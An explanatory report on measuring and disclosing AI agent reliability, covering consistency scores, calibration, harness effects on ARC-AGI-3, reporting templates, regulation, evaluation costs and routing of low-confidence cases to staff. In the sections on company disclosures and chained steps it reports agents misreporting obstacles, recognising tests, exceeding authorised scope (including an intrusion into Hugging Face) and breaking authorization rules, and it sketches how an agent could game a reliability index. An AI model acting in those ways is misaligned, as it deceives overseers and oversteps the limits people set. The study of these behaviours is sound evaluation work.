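Newer models come closer to the limit. GPT-6.2 Astra, the top model on Humanity's First Exam, answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. At that accuracy, its chance of getting the same prompt right four times in a row had to lie between 91.5% (if errors fell at random) and 97.8% (if it always failed the same prompts). The actual figure was 97.5%, so the model was also very consistent. The ranking of the leading models hardly changed when the score required repeated success, so accuracy alone would have been enough to choose the best model on that benchmark.

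Accuracy alone is not enough to decide what to trust a model with. If a system fails 1% of the time at random, someone who gives it the same job every day has only a 37% chance of 100 successful days in a row. If instead the same 1% of jobs always fail, the other 99% succeed every day. So the difference between random and repeatable failures matters even at 99% accuracy, if the system does the job often enough.

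Many tasks are still far from that limit, too. On SaaS-Bench's office tasks, the best agents fully completed only 3.8%.

In their plain-language account, Rabanser and colleagues say that reliability would stop being a separate concern for autonomous, high-stakes work if accuracy reached 99.9% to 99.999%. In early 2026, they doubted that agents based on language models were on track to reach that range. A service that handles 10,000 requests a day would fail ten times a day at 99.9% and once every ten days at 99.999%. Humanity's Last Exam can't show whether models are close to this accuracy, because its designers kept only prompts that some model had failed. Showing 99.999% accuracy by testing alone would take about 300,000 independent runs without a failure.

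### Narrow tests and gaming

The study's two benchmarks cover web research and airline customer service. The PREreview reviewer points out that neither represents medicine, law or finance, where requirements are stricter and failures take different forms. The researchers accept this limitation, and their own results show how much an agent's index can depend on the benchmark. GPT-5.5's index is 0.89 on τ-bench but 0.79 on GAIA, where an agent that solved only 25.7% of the tasks scored 0.82.

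They also used only one scaffold per benchmark. The reviewer objects that developers mostly improve reliability through the scaffold, by adding retries, fallbacks and points where a person must approve an action. Reliability could therefore be improving faster in commercial products than the slow trend across models in a fixed scaffold suggests. The researchers plan to test Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, two widely used coding agents. Until they do, the finding applies to models in Princeton's scaffolds.

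The temperature setting could affect the trend as well as individual scores, because the researchers couldn't set the temperature to zero for reasoning models. If zero temperature made the older models more consistent, some of the lack of progress would come from the test conditions. Running the older models at their default temperatures would show how much.

The choice of scores is partly subjective. Fixing the list before the experiments reduced the risk of choosing scores to fit the hypothesis, but it couldn't show that they were the right ones. The broad trend remained after the Princeton group corrected the consistency formula, closed the leaks of GAIA answers and added newer models. This is useful evidence that the trend is robust, although it comes from the same team and the same two benchmarks.

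The researchers warn that developers could optimize for the scores without fixing the failures behind them. For example, an agent could always solve the same easy task out of 100, however it is worded, and immediately give up on the other 99. If it stated 100% confidence on the task it solves and 0% on the rest, and followed the same steps at the same cost every time, it would score a perfect 1.00 on the index with 1% accuracy. Publishing accuracy beside the index would expose this agent, but one that gave up only on the tasks it finds hardest would be less obvious.

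### Recovery, reasoning and time

Pan and colleagues propose keeping Princeton's four dimensions and adding two, recoverability and governability, for systems that retain memory or act on the outside world.

Recoverability covers whether people or software can detect, stop and reverse a failure, and how long that takes. Suppose two agents cancel the wrong booking, and one notices and restores it a minute later. τ-bench would pass the agent that fixed its mistake if the final database was correct, but none of Princeton's scores measures how quickly or how often an agent recovers. Governability covers whether people can audit and restrict a system over time, including whether it deletes data when required. Both depend heavily on the software around the model, which is why Princeton leaves ease of repair out of its profile, but someone who deploys an agent relies on the whole system.

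Pan and colleagues also want evaluators to check reasoning. Under their definition, a correct answer that follows from an invalid argument is still a failure, while an agent that notices a gap in its reasoning and asks for help has behaved reliably. They acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer, and warn against treating a check of that reasoning as proof.

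Errors can build up over longer tasks. Kahn describes a study by Kwansub Yun and Claire Hast of three medical AI tools used in sequence. One reads mammograms with 90% accuracy, one transcribes examinations with 85% accuracy, and one makes diagnoses with 97% accuracy. The chain's reported reliability, 74%, equals 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.97. That multiplication is valid only if the tools fail independently, and Pan and colleagues warn against assuming this because agents built on the same model often fail together. If every tool has to succeed and we know only their accuracies, the chain could work anywhere from 72% to 85% of the time.

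Princeton's index does not measure how performance changes as tasks get longer. Rabanser and colleagues list this as future work and give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose behaviour deteriorated in long conversations, which Microsoft then limited in length. Pan and colleagues recommend survival analysis, which estimates the chance of a first failure at each point among the runs that have got that far without one. They cite a study of long dialogues in which abrupt changes of meaning sharply raised the risk that a model would contradict itself.

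One analysis measures failures against the amount of use, using 479 occasions on which self-driving cars from four companies left autonomous mode during tests on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's rate per mile fell by about 2% a month, which looked like weak evidence of improvement under a standard model of random events. But the events varied more from month to month than that model allows, and after correcting for this, the decline was indistinguishable from no change. Cruise and Pony AI still showed declines after the correction. The same method could track an agent's reliability after each update, with tool calls or hours of work in place of miles.

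## What reports disclose, and what they should

Readers can check a reliability profile only if the report also describes the test behind it. The table below is an example disclosure for a hypothetical airline agent that handles refunds and booking changes.

| Entry | Specimen | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 200 requests, each with its own customer and booking; airline staff wrote them in September 2026 and never published them | Whether the tasks resemble the real job, are independent, and could have leaked into training data |
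| Runs per task | 5 unchanged, 1 on each of 5 rewordings, 5 with tool faults, 5 with altered data formats (4,000 runs in all) | How much evidence supports each score |
| Model version | Model M, snapshot of 14 October 2026, with standard safeguards | Whether customers get the same version |
| Scaffold | The airline's own tool loop, version 3.2, with code and prompts attached; keeps the full history; 40 steps at most | Whether the scaffold could explain a difference from another report |
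| Settings | Default temperature, high reasoning, 10-minute limit, run on 2–6 November 2026 | Whether two reports used similar conditions |
| Accuracy | 74.0% (95% interval 68.7–79.3% for new tasks of this kind, 72.5–75.5% for a rerun of these tasks) | Whether a gap between two agents could be chance |
| pass^5 | 60%; another 25% of tasks solved on some runs and 15% on none | Whether failures are repeatable |
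| Worst-variant score | 52% of tasks solved in all 5 rewordings; average accuracy 70% | Whether some wordings fail even when the average holds up |
| Faults and formats | 71% when 5% of tool calls fail, 73% with altered formats | Whether the agent copes with ordinary technical trouble |
| Confidence | Calibration error 0.11 (average confidence 85%), discrimination 0.67, skill score 0.02 | Whether users can rely on the agent's own warnings |
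| Breaches | 12 low, 5 medium and 1 high in the 1,000 unchanged runs; rules attached | How often serious harm occurs, under the reader's own weights |
| Judge | Model J, version and prompt attached; people read all 23 flagged runs, confirmed 18, and found no breach in 100 others | How far to trust the breach counts |
| Exclusions | 4 tasks dropped before testing because of wrong answer keys; 9 runs repeated after server crashes; 40 timeouts counted as failures | Whether the evaluator removed inconvenient results |
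| Cost | $1.84 per run on average, $12 at most | Whether the accuracy is affordable |
| Per-task results | Released for every run, under anonymous task numbers | Every score above |

The worst-variant score here needs only one run per wording. If rewording made no difference, solving a task once in each of five wordings would be as likely as solving it five times in the original wording, which is pass^5. The drop from 60% to 52% therefore estimates how much rewording lowers the score, beyond ordinary variation between runs.

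The exclusions row matters because an evaluator can raise accuracy by discarding failures. If this evaluator had excluded the 40 timed-out runs, accuracy would have been 740 out of 960, or 77%.

In the judge row, a check of 100 unflagged runs found no missed breaches, but a sample that small can't rule out breaches in up to about 3% of all unflagged runs. Adding these to the 1.8% of runs in which reviewers confirmed a breach could make the true rate well over twice the reported one. Readers can work this out only because the report gives the sample size.

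### Why the setup matters

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of game-like environments in which an agent has to discover the rules and the goal for itself. The organisation behind it publishes results under two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives scores and costs for both:

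| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

Raising reasoning effort from medium to max adds 24 points in the standard harness and almost nothing with the adapter. More effort also costs less, because the model finishes the games in fewer actions. Readers could not predict either pattern from a single score in the table.

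*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with a provider adapter. It scored 70.3% on the standard harness, according to the ARC Prize result quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). On the standard harness, the new model improved on the old one by 7.6 points. Someone who mistakenly compared the old model's adapter score with the new model's standard score would see a fall of about 30 points, while someone who compared the old model's standard score with the new model's adapter score would see a gain of 37 points.

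Astra's standard score and its adapter score both came from a harness, so the headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. The standard harness discards information the model would otherwise use. A company that plans to use OpenAI's own interface, with reasoning preserved, may learn more from the adapter score. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, because every model gets the same treatment. A report should give both scores if it has them, and name the harness wherever it gives only one.

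The opening of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives only the higher figure, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score".

Minor settings can also decide a ranking. Mowshowitz notes that Claude Fable 5.2 led the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis at its maximum reasoning effort, but tied with its rivals at 62 one setting lower. A model's name can be ambiguous too. Anthropic sells one underlying model as Claude Fable, with extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and as Claude Mythos, with fewer. If a safeguard blocks a task that counts towards the score, the two products can get different results even though their weights are identical.

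Evaluators themselves get these entries wrong. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the reasoning effort listed for Fable's best result on a business simulation from "max" to "high". It also changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. Readers learned of both corrections because the card has a dated changelog, which takes little effort to add to any disclosure.

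### What companies publish

AI companies describe new models in system cards or model cards, which can run to hundreds of pages, and in shorter announcements and evaluation notes. These documents include a good deal of the specimen's setup information but much less of its reliability information.

Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) gives the exact model identifier, the reasoning setting and the sampling settings (the defaults) in its methodology paragraph, and states that scores come from single attempts without voting among several answers. On repeated runs, it says only that Google averages over "multiple trials for smaller benchmarks", without giving the number of trials or defining "smaller". A reader can tell that Google considered the variation between runs large enough to reduce, but not how much of it remains.

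The newest system cards give most of their space to severe risks. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a section-by-section review of OpenAI's November card, has headings on biological and cyber threats, AI self-improvement, safeguards, jailbreak resistance, alignment and monitoring. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the equivalent review of Anthropic's card, has a similar list, with sections on agent safety and on attacks hidden in the material an agent reads. Neither review has a heading for agreement between runs or for calibration. The reviews concentrate on what is new, so they are an incomplete guide to the cards, but they show where the emphasis lies.

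Some findings in the cards do bear on reliability. OpenAI found that its new models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. A user who relies on an agent's own account of a task needs to know that, and none of the four dimensions in Princeton's profile would capture it directly. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests, which makes every safety score measured on it weaker evidence.

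Reports often give breach rates without the number of cases tested. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement describes a new test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when facing a difficult or impossible task. An incident in which the company's agents broke into the platform Hugging Face prompted the test. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, exceeded its scope in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. A drop that large is probably real, but the passage doesn't give the number of cases, which affects how high GPT-6 Astra's true rate could be. Zero breaches in 50 independent cases would leave a 95% upper bound of about 6%, while zero in 3,000 would leave one of 0.1%. The passage also says that the older model ran "without production safeguards" but doesn't say whether the newer one did. One more sentence could have given the number of cases and the newer model's safeguards.

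Smaller organisations sometimes disclose more. Roig lists the number of runs for each of the 35 model configurations, so a reader can see that the Claude 3.5 Haiku interval rests on three runs. Twenty-nine configurations ran eight times, and the six that hit infrastructure problems ran between three and seven times. Roig also publishes the definitions of all the task templates and warns against comparing running times across different hardware.

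A safety report from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs shared benchmarks, warns of "considerable variance" in its results, which it attributes to the choice of prompts and to the automatic graders. That is more candid than most product announcements, but readers can't judge from a verbal warning whether two systems' grades really differ, as they could if the report gave intervals.

### What the audits found

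Several research groups have counted what evaluations and companies disclose. The main audits don't include an exact count of reports with a reliability profile, but the closest counts are low.

- *Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models.
- The 2025 AI Agent Index, which documents 30 prominent agents, found that 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests and 23 had no information about third-party testing. Only four had a system card for the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it.
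- The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although the 2025 edition also changed the indicators.
- Zhang and colleagues looked at 30 language models in October 2024 and found that nine came with information about overlap between training data and test data, as Roig recounts.

The agent index is the most worrying of these for anyone who deploys an agent. A model card describes a model running in its maker's scaffold, while a customer buys a product with a different scaffold, different tools and a system prompt the customer may never see. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that such changes can matter far more than a new version of the model.

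Company reports may be no better than the research papers in the benchmark review, because companies mostly report scores on the same benchmarks, and few benchmarks make an uncertainty interval part of the standard result. Benchmark designers could change this quickly by refusing to list a score without an interval.

### What laws and standards ask for

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to legally requiring a reliability profile. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The provider must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also cover the accuracy and robustness that the provider tested and that users can expect, along with any known circumstances that could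 change them.

The Act attaches no measurements to the words "robustness" and "consistently", though they resemble the Princeton dimensions. "Consistently" concerns a system's whole lifetime rather than repeated runs of one task. The articles don't require providers to report the number of runs, a confidence interval or results under perturbations. A provider could declare 74% accuracy, name the metric, describe the system's robustness in general terms, and argue that it had complied. The Act requires the European Commission to encourage work on benchmarks and measurement methods, and technical standards could eventually supply the detail.

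These articles also apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. The invented airline agent would probably fall outside them. The Act originally scheduled most high-risk duties to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

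The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they meet the Act's duties. Under its safety chapter, which covers only the most capable models, signatories should make their evaluations of severe risks internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. They should also give the EU's AI Office at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples help a regulator see what a test looked like, but they are far too few to check a score.

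In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has addressed the subject most directly, in non-binding documents. Its AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft, sets out good practice for choosing, running and reporting automated benchmarks. AI 800-3, from February 2026, covers the statistics. It separates a system's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, as the two intervals in the specimen do. An evaluator who followed both documents would produce a sound accuracy figure, but neither requires a full profile.

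Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), submitted to NIST in March, argues that unreliable behaviour is a security risk even when nobody is attacking. For example, an agent that approves a refund on three of five identical requests is enforcing the company's access rules inconsistently. The Princeton group contends that NIST's existing frameworks for security controls and AI risk do not fully cover such failures. It wants NIST to standardise tests with repeated runs, perturbations and confidence ratings, check the quality of benchmarks, and issue guidance for particular fields such as health care and finance.

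State laws on frontier AI address catastrophes rather than everyday failures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks and reports of serious incidents. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to a July 2026 summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. None of the three laws requires run counts or perturbation results, though an auditor might ask how often a developer repeated its tests.

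International standards leave the same gap. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and a company can be certified without publishing any test score. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, and TS 4213 covers measuring how well a system sorts items into categories. Both predate the current generation of agents, and neither defines a test for a system that uses tools over dozens of steps.

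So publishing a single accuracy figure from a single run does not in itself break any of these rules. Customers can do more to change this than the current rules do, because they can require the missing entries in their contracts.

### Formats for reporting

Researchers have proposed several templates for evaluation reports, which differ mainly in who is supposed to read them.

STREAM (2025) is a standard for the evaluation sections of model reports, written with chemical and biological risks in mind. It calls for reports to state what the test measured and why that matters to the threat, how the evaluators graded it, how hard they tried to get the model's best performance, how uncertain the scores are, and how people did on the same test. Its readers are outsiders who must decide whether a company's conclusion about danger follows from its evidence. Much of it would carry over to ordinary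 agents, but a reliability profile should describe performance under the settings customers will use, rather than the model's best performance.

*Eval Factsheets* (2025) describes the evaluation itself, much like a nutrition label. The sheet covers who made the evaluation, what it measures, what it consists of, how it works, and what evidence there is that it is valid and robust. The same sheet can be used for every model tested, so it could hold the specimen's entries for tasks, grading rules and known errors, but not a particular agent's scores or scaffold.

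Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition of researchers, defines a common file format for evaluation results. Software can use it to read scores from different testing tools, together with the model, the settings and, where available, the result on each item. This format would help most with reliability, because a reader who has every result can calculate pass^k, intervals and paired differences without the evaluator's help. The reader can also correct an evaluator's formula if it turns out to be wrong, as the Princeton group's consistency formula did.

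The three fit together fairly well. A fact sheet describes the benchmark, a results file records the runs, and a short report in the style of STREAM explains what the figures mean. But a shared file format can't make up for missing runs. Even a machine-readable file can't show whether the agent would succeed on another attempt if it has only one result per task.

### What a full profile costs

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks cost about $40,000, an average of $1.84 per run. At this price, running each of the specimen's 200 tasks once would cost about $370, and the full profile, at twenty runs per task, about $7,400.

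Costs vary widely around the average. Twenty passes through the same benchmark would cost about $13,300 for one of the two Claude Opus 4 agents described earlier and $33,700 for the other. The ARC-AGI-3 evaluation of GPT-6 Astra cost $26,098 at max effort in the standard harness, so twenty passes would cost more than half a million dollars.

Cost is a strong objection to twenty runs of everything, but parts of a profile need no additional runs at all:

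| What the evaluator does | Runs per task | Cost for 200 tasks | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 1 | $370 | Accuracy |
| Single run, plus a confidence rating and a judge | 1 | $530 | Calibration, discrimination, breach counts |
| Three unchanged runs and three rewordings, with ratings and judge on the unchanged runs | 6 | $2,700 | Consistency, pass^3, a worst-variant score |
| The specimen's full protocol, with ratings and judge on the unchanged runs | 20 | $8,200 | Tool faults, altered formats, tighter estimates |

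The costs of rating and judging are estimated for a run that leaves a 50,000-token record, which a model reads twice, once to rate its confidence and once to look for breaches. At the price of $8 per million input tokens given in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), that comes to 80 cents per run. The model's short replies add little, and a cheaper judge or a discount for text the model has already processed would lower the figure.

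The option in the second row of the table is the best value. It costs about $160 more than measuring accuracy alone and gives at least a first estimate of two of the four dimensions, so cost is not a good reason for a report on a 200-task benchmark to omit them.

Human labor can cost more than running the model. Reading the specimen's 23 flagged runs and 100 others at ten minutes each takes more than 20 hours. Writing good paraphrases, or checking ones a model wrote, also takes time. This is the work evaluators are most tempted to skip, and skipping it caused several of the problems described in earlier sections, from faulty answer keys to paraphrases that give away a step.

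For a large developer, even the ARC-AGI-3 figure is small next to the cost of training a model. The expense is a bigger obstacle for universities and for small companies that deploy agents. They can run the perturbations on a random quarter of the tasks, accept wider intervals, and state that they did so. The number of runs they need depends on the size of the difference they need to detect.

### Keeping tests and models secret

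Full disclosure conflicts with the need to keep some tests secret. Once a benchmark's questions are public, they can end up in training data, and later scores may measure memorization. In one early case that Roig describes, GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems published before 5 September 2021 but none published after that date.

Evaluators can avoid much of the conflict by publishing results without the questions. A file can show that task 117 succeeded on four of five runs, at a stated cost and confidence, without revealing the task itself. Readers can still calculate every interval, and they can compare two agents task by task if both files number the tasks the same way. But they can't judge whether the tasks are fair. Reviewers found the errors in τ-bench's airline tasks because they could read the tasks. A secret benchmark therefore needs an independent reviewer with access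 to the questions, and its report should include the number of tasks the reviewer rejected.

Testing a commercial model also compromises the secrecy of a private benchmark, because the evaluator normally sends the questions to the company's servers. The company could instead hand over the model's weights, but these are among its most valuable property. Contracts and promises not to keep logs reduce the evaluator's risk, but the evaluator has to trust the company to honour them.

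In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot that removes most of this need for trust (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The company puts its model's weights and the evaluators put their questions into a secure enclave, a sealed section of a server whose contents the operator can't read. Neither side sees the other's material, and cryptographic checks let each side verify that its own stays private.

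OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* gives more detail on the evaluation, which tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. OpenMined, a non-profit, wrote the software that lets each party submit and approve the code that runs inside the enclave. AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, tested the model with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts. Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses. In a 2024 rehearsal, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tried the same software with only public material (the GPT-2 model and part of an open biology dataset).

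The pilot is real progress on contamination, and it counters the claim that outsiders can't test a proprietary model unless one side exposes something confidential. But the enclave ran on Google's own cloud, so although evaluators no longer depend on the company's promises, they still depend on the security of its hardware and software. The model was also small and from an older generation. And because Google can't see the responses, it can't point out errors in the answer key, so independent review of the questions matters more.

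The method also suits question-and-answer tests better than tests of agents. An agent working on a GAIA task searches the open web, and its searches would reveal the question to anyone who can see the traffic. Evaluators could instead put a simulated website or a company database inside the enclave, as τ-bench's design would allow, but the test would be less realistic.

An evaluator working in an enclave can still run each task five times or reword it. The announcement gives no scores, so it doesn't show what a double-blind reliability profile would look like. A useful next pilot would release the specimen's entries, with anonymous per-task results, from inside the enclave, so that evaluators could no longer use confidentiality as an excuse for publishing only an average.

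### Gaming and selective reporting

A developer can make its results on a secret test look better, without seeing the test, by running several configurations and publishing the best score. Suppose five configurations of the specimen agent are equally good, and each score has a standard error of 0.77 points, the standard error for rerunning the same tasks. The highest of the five scores will be about 0.9 points too high on average, from selection alone. With one run per task instead of five, it will be about 2 points too high on average.

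Choosing which benchmarks to show can do more damage. Mowshowitz judges that OpenAI's charts for GPT-6.2 Astra are "somewhat selected" to make the model look good, though readers can click through to other results. A developer can limit the problem by listing every benchmark and configuration it ran, including those left out of the charts. It can also fix the protocol before testing starts, as the Princeton group did with its choice of scores. If the developer publishes the plan with a date, outsiders can verify that the protocol was fixed in advance.

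Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate new versions of their tasks by renaming fields, reordering data and changing the rate of tool failures, so that an agent can't succeed by looking up or memorising answers. Roig's benchmark already does something similar, filling each of 19 question templates with 30 sets of random values to produce 570 items per run. Developers can still train on the 19 kinds of question. Items that share a template also aren't independent, so for claims about new kinds of office work, the effective sample size is much closer to 19 than to 570. A report should therefore disclose both the number of templates and the number of items.

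Published profiles could also create a false sense of security. Rabanser and colleagues warn that companies might use good reliability scores to justify deploying an agent too early, when such scores are at best a necessary condition for deployment. They add that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share. These are reasons to use the scores carefully, but not good reasons to withhold them, because companies already justify deployment with accuracy figures alone, which give a buyer even less to check.

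## Using a profile to decide on deployment

Whether a profile is good enough depends on who checks the agent's output, whether anyone can undo its mistakes and how many requests it handles. Suppose an airline gets 10,000 refund requests a month and its agent decides 90% of them correctly. If the agent acts alone, it makes 1,000 mistakes a month. A customer who is wrongly refused can complain and still get the money, but a refund sent to the wrong person is much harder to recover. Staff could check every decision, but at ten minutes each that would take about 1,670 hours a month, or the work of ten full-time employees.

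### Assisting a person or acting alone

Rabanser and colleagues distinguish agents that assist a person from agents that act alone. A programmer reads a coding assistant's suggestion before using it, so a bad suggestion is usually just annoying. The researchers think this is why coding assistants have spread so widely despite their imperfect reliability. When an agent acts alone, its output is the final action. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest might be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when acting alone, so they propose stricter reliability requirements for more autonomous agents. Princeton University's submission to NIST adds that being able to reverse an action matters most when nobody reviews the action first.

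The proposal is sensible, but it relies on the reviewer catching mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and need to supervise agents while they work. A refund decision based on a misread booking can look reasonable to someone who doesn't open the booking. Reviewers may also stop looking closely after a long series of correct decisions. The airline can test how well its staff catch errors by planting known ones among the cases and counting how many they find.

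### Sending the least confident cases to staff

The airline could also send staff the requests on which the agent is least confident, say 3,000 of them, and let the agent handle the other 7,000 alone. If the agent's confidence doesn't predict failure, staff would receive 300 of the 1,000 failures, leaving 700 among the requests the agent handles. If staff instead receive 800 of the failures, 200 remain.

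This method needs good discrimination, meaning that the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. Calibration matters much less, because the airline uses only the order of the ratings. The table shows estimates of how many errors would remain at different levels of discrimination, assuming that the ratings for successes and for failures follow bell curves of equal width.

| Discrimination | Share of failures sent to staff | Errors left among 7,000 automated cases |
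|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (uninformative) | 30% | 700 |
| 0.53 (median agent on τ-bench) | 33% | 670 |
| 0.75 (median agent on GAIA) | 63% | 370 |
| 0.86 | 80% | 200 |

Customer service is the closer match for refunds, and there the median agent's confidence would remove hardly more errors than choosing requests at random.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this kind of routing with 16 agents on 750 clinical audits. In one type of audit, the agent reads a patient's records and decides whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The researchers used half the cases to choose a confidence cut-off for each agent, then fixed it and tested it on the other half. The success rate of the agent and its reviewers together is

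Overall success = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases the agent handles alone, a is its success rate on those cases, and h is the success rate on cases that go to people. They assumed that h was 90% instead of measuring it.

Two of the agents, running on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, the GPT-5.4 agent sent 39.2% of cases to people and the Sonnet 5 agent sent 29.6%. Chatrath and colleagues attribute the difference to Sonnet 5's better discrimination (0.68 versus 0.60).

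Qwen 3.7 Plus had the best discrimination of all 16 agents and the same accuracy as MiniMax M3, but it sent 61.9% of cases to people, compared with MiniMax's 33.9%. Some of this difference may be due to the available cut-offs. Agents tend to repeat a few confidence values, so a small change in the cut-off can send many more cases to people. Both agents overshot the target for overall success rate, one reaching 83% and the other 86%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence ratings, and no cut-off met the target without sending every case to a person.

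The formula also shows how much the refund example depends on the staff's accuracy. The total of 200 errors assumes that the staff get all 3,000 of their cases right. If they get 90% right, they add 300 errors, for a total of 500. If the agent's confidence were also uninformative, the total would be 1,000, the same as if the agent had handled every case alone.

### Where automation pays

Suppose an agent run costs $1 and a request handled by staff costs $6. For simplicity, assume again that staff make no mistakes.

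| Who handles the requests | Cost before errors | Errors | Total if an error costs $10 | Total at $40 | Total at $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | $10,000 | 1,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 | $210,000 |
| Agent, with 30% to staff, uninformative confidence | $28,000 | 700 | $35,000 | $56,000 | $168,000 |
| Agent, with 30% to staff, informative confidence | $28,000 | 200 | $30,000 | $36,000 | $68,000 |
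| Staff alone | $60,000 | 0 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |

Using the agent alone is cheapest if an error costs less than $22.50. Routing with informative confidence is cheapest from $22.50 to $160, and above that the airline should leave the work to its staff. Routing with uninformative confidence is never cheapest, so an airline whose agent has poor discrimination should automate either all requests or none, unless it finds another way to identify the risky ones.

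Reviewing a case is worthwhile when the chance of an error multiplied by the cost of that error exceeds the cost of the review. About 27% of the 3,000 least confident cases are wrong, so a $6 review of one of them is worthwhile if an error costs more than $22.50.

Staff make mistakes too, which strengthens the case for the agent. If they get 2% of requests wrong, informative routing remains cheaper than staff alone as long as an error costs less than about $530.

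### Excluding requests and retrying

Consistency determines what else the airline can do about its 1,000 failures. Suppose the agent fails on every request involving a ticket bought partly with loyalty points, and on no others. The airline can send those 1,000 requests to staff and automate the other 9,000. That costs $15,000 and leaves no errors, which is better than any option in the table.

If every request instead has the same 10% chance of failure, exclusions don't help much, because removing any 1,000 requests removes only about 100 failures. Retries help a lot if something can check the result. With a perfect check, a second attempt at the 1,000 failed requests leaves 100 failures, and a third leaves 10, for a total of only 11,100 runs.

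The quality of the check limits how much retries help. If the check misses a fifth of failures, about 217 wrong decisions get through however many retries the airline allows. A program can easily confirm that a refund doesn't exceed the fare, but it may not be able to tell whether a medical certificate is genuine. The check also has to happen before the airline sends the money, or a retry could pay the customer twice.

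The outcome consistency score helps tell these cases apart. At 90% accuracy, a score of 0.64 after correction for the number of runs means that failures are random, and a score of 1 means that the same requests always fail. Real agents usually score somewhere in between. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation non-profit METR, gives an example. On software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where retries could help.

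Even with a high score, the airline may not be able to exclude the failures. Someone has to recognise a risky request before the agent starts, and the requests that fail repeatedly may have nothing obvious in common. In Kelly and colleagues' tests on families of four similar prompts, a model's failure on one prompt only weakly predicted failure on the others.

### Chained steps and longer jobs

Suppose a refund takes five steps, and the agent gets each step right 98% of the time. If failures are independent, it completes 0.98⁵, or about 90%, of requests. If the airline adds rebooking and baggage claims, and the job grows to twenty steps, the completion rate falls to 67%. To keep it at 90%, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

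The independence assumption often fails. The agent could complete up to 98% of the twenty-step jobs if it makes all its mistakes on the same few unusual tickets, but would complete only 60% if no job contains more than one mistake. An agent that notices and corrects its own mistakes will also complete more jobs than the multiplication gives.

A safeguard is less effective when it fails on the same cases as the agent it checks. If the agent is wrong on 10% of requests and a second agent independently misses a fifth of those errors, errors get through on only 2% of requests. But if both agents use the same model and misread the same clause of the refund policy, the second may approve most of the first one's mistakes. Pan and colleagues warn of such joint failures. They also cite experiments in which agents broke authorization rules more often as the chain of delegation grew longer, even where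 they completed more tasks.

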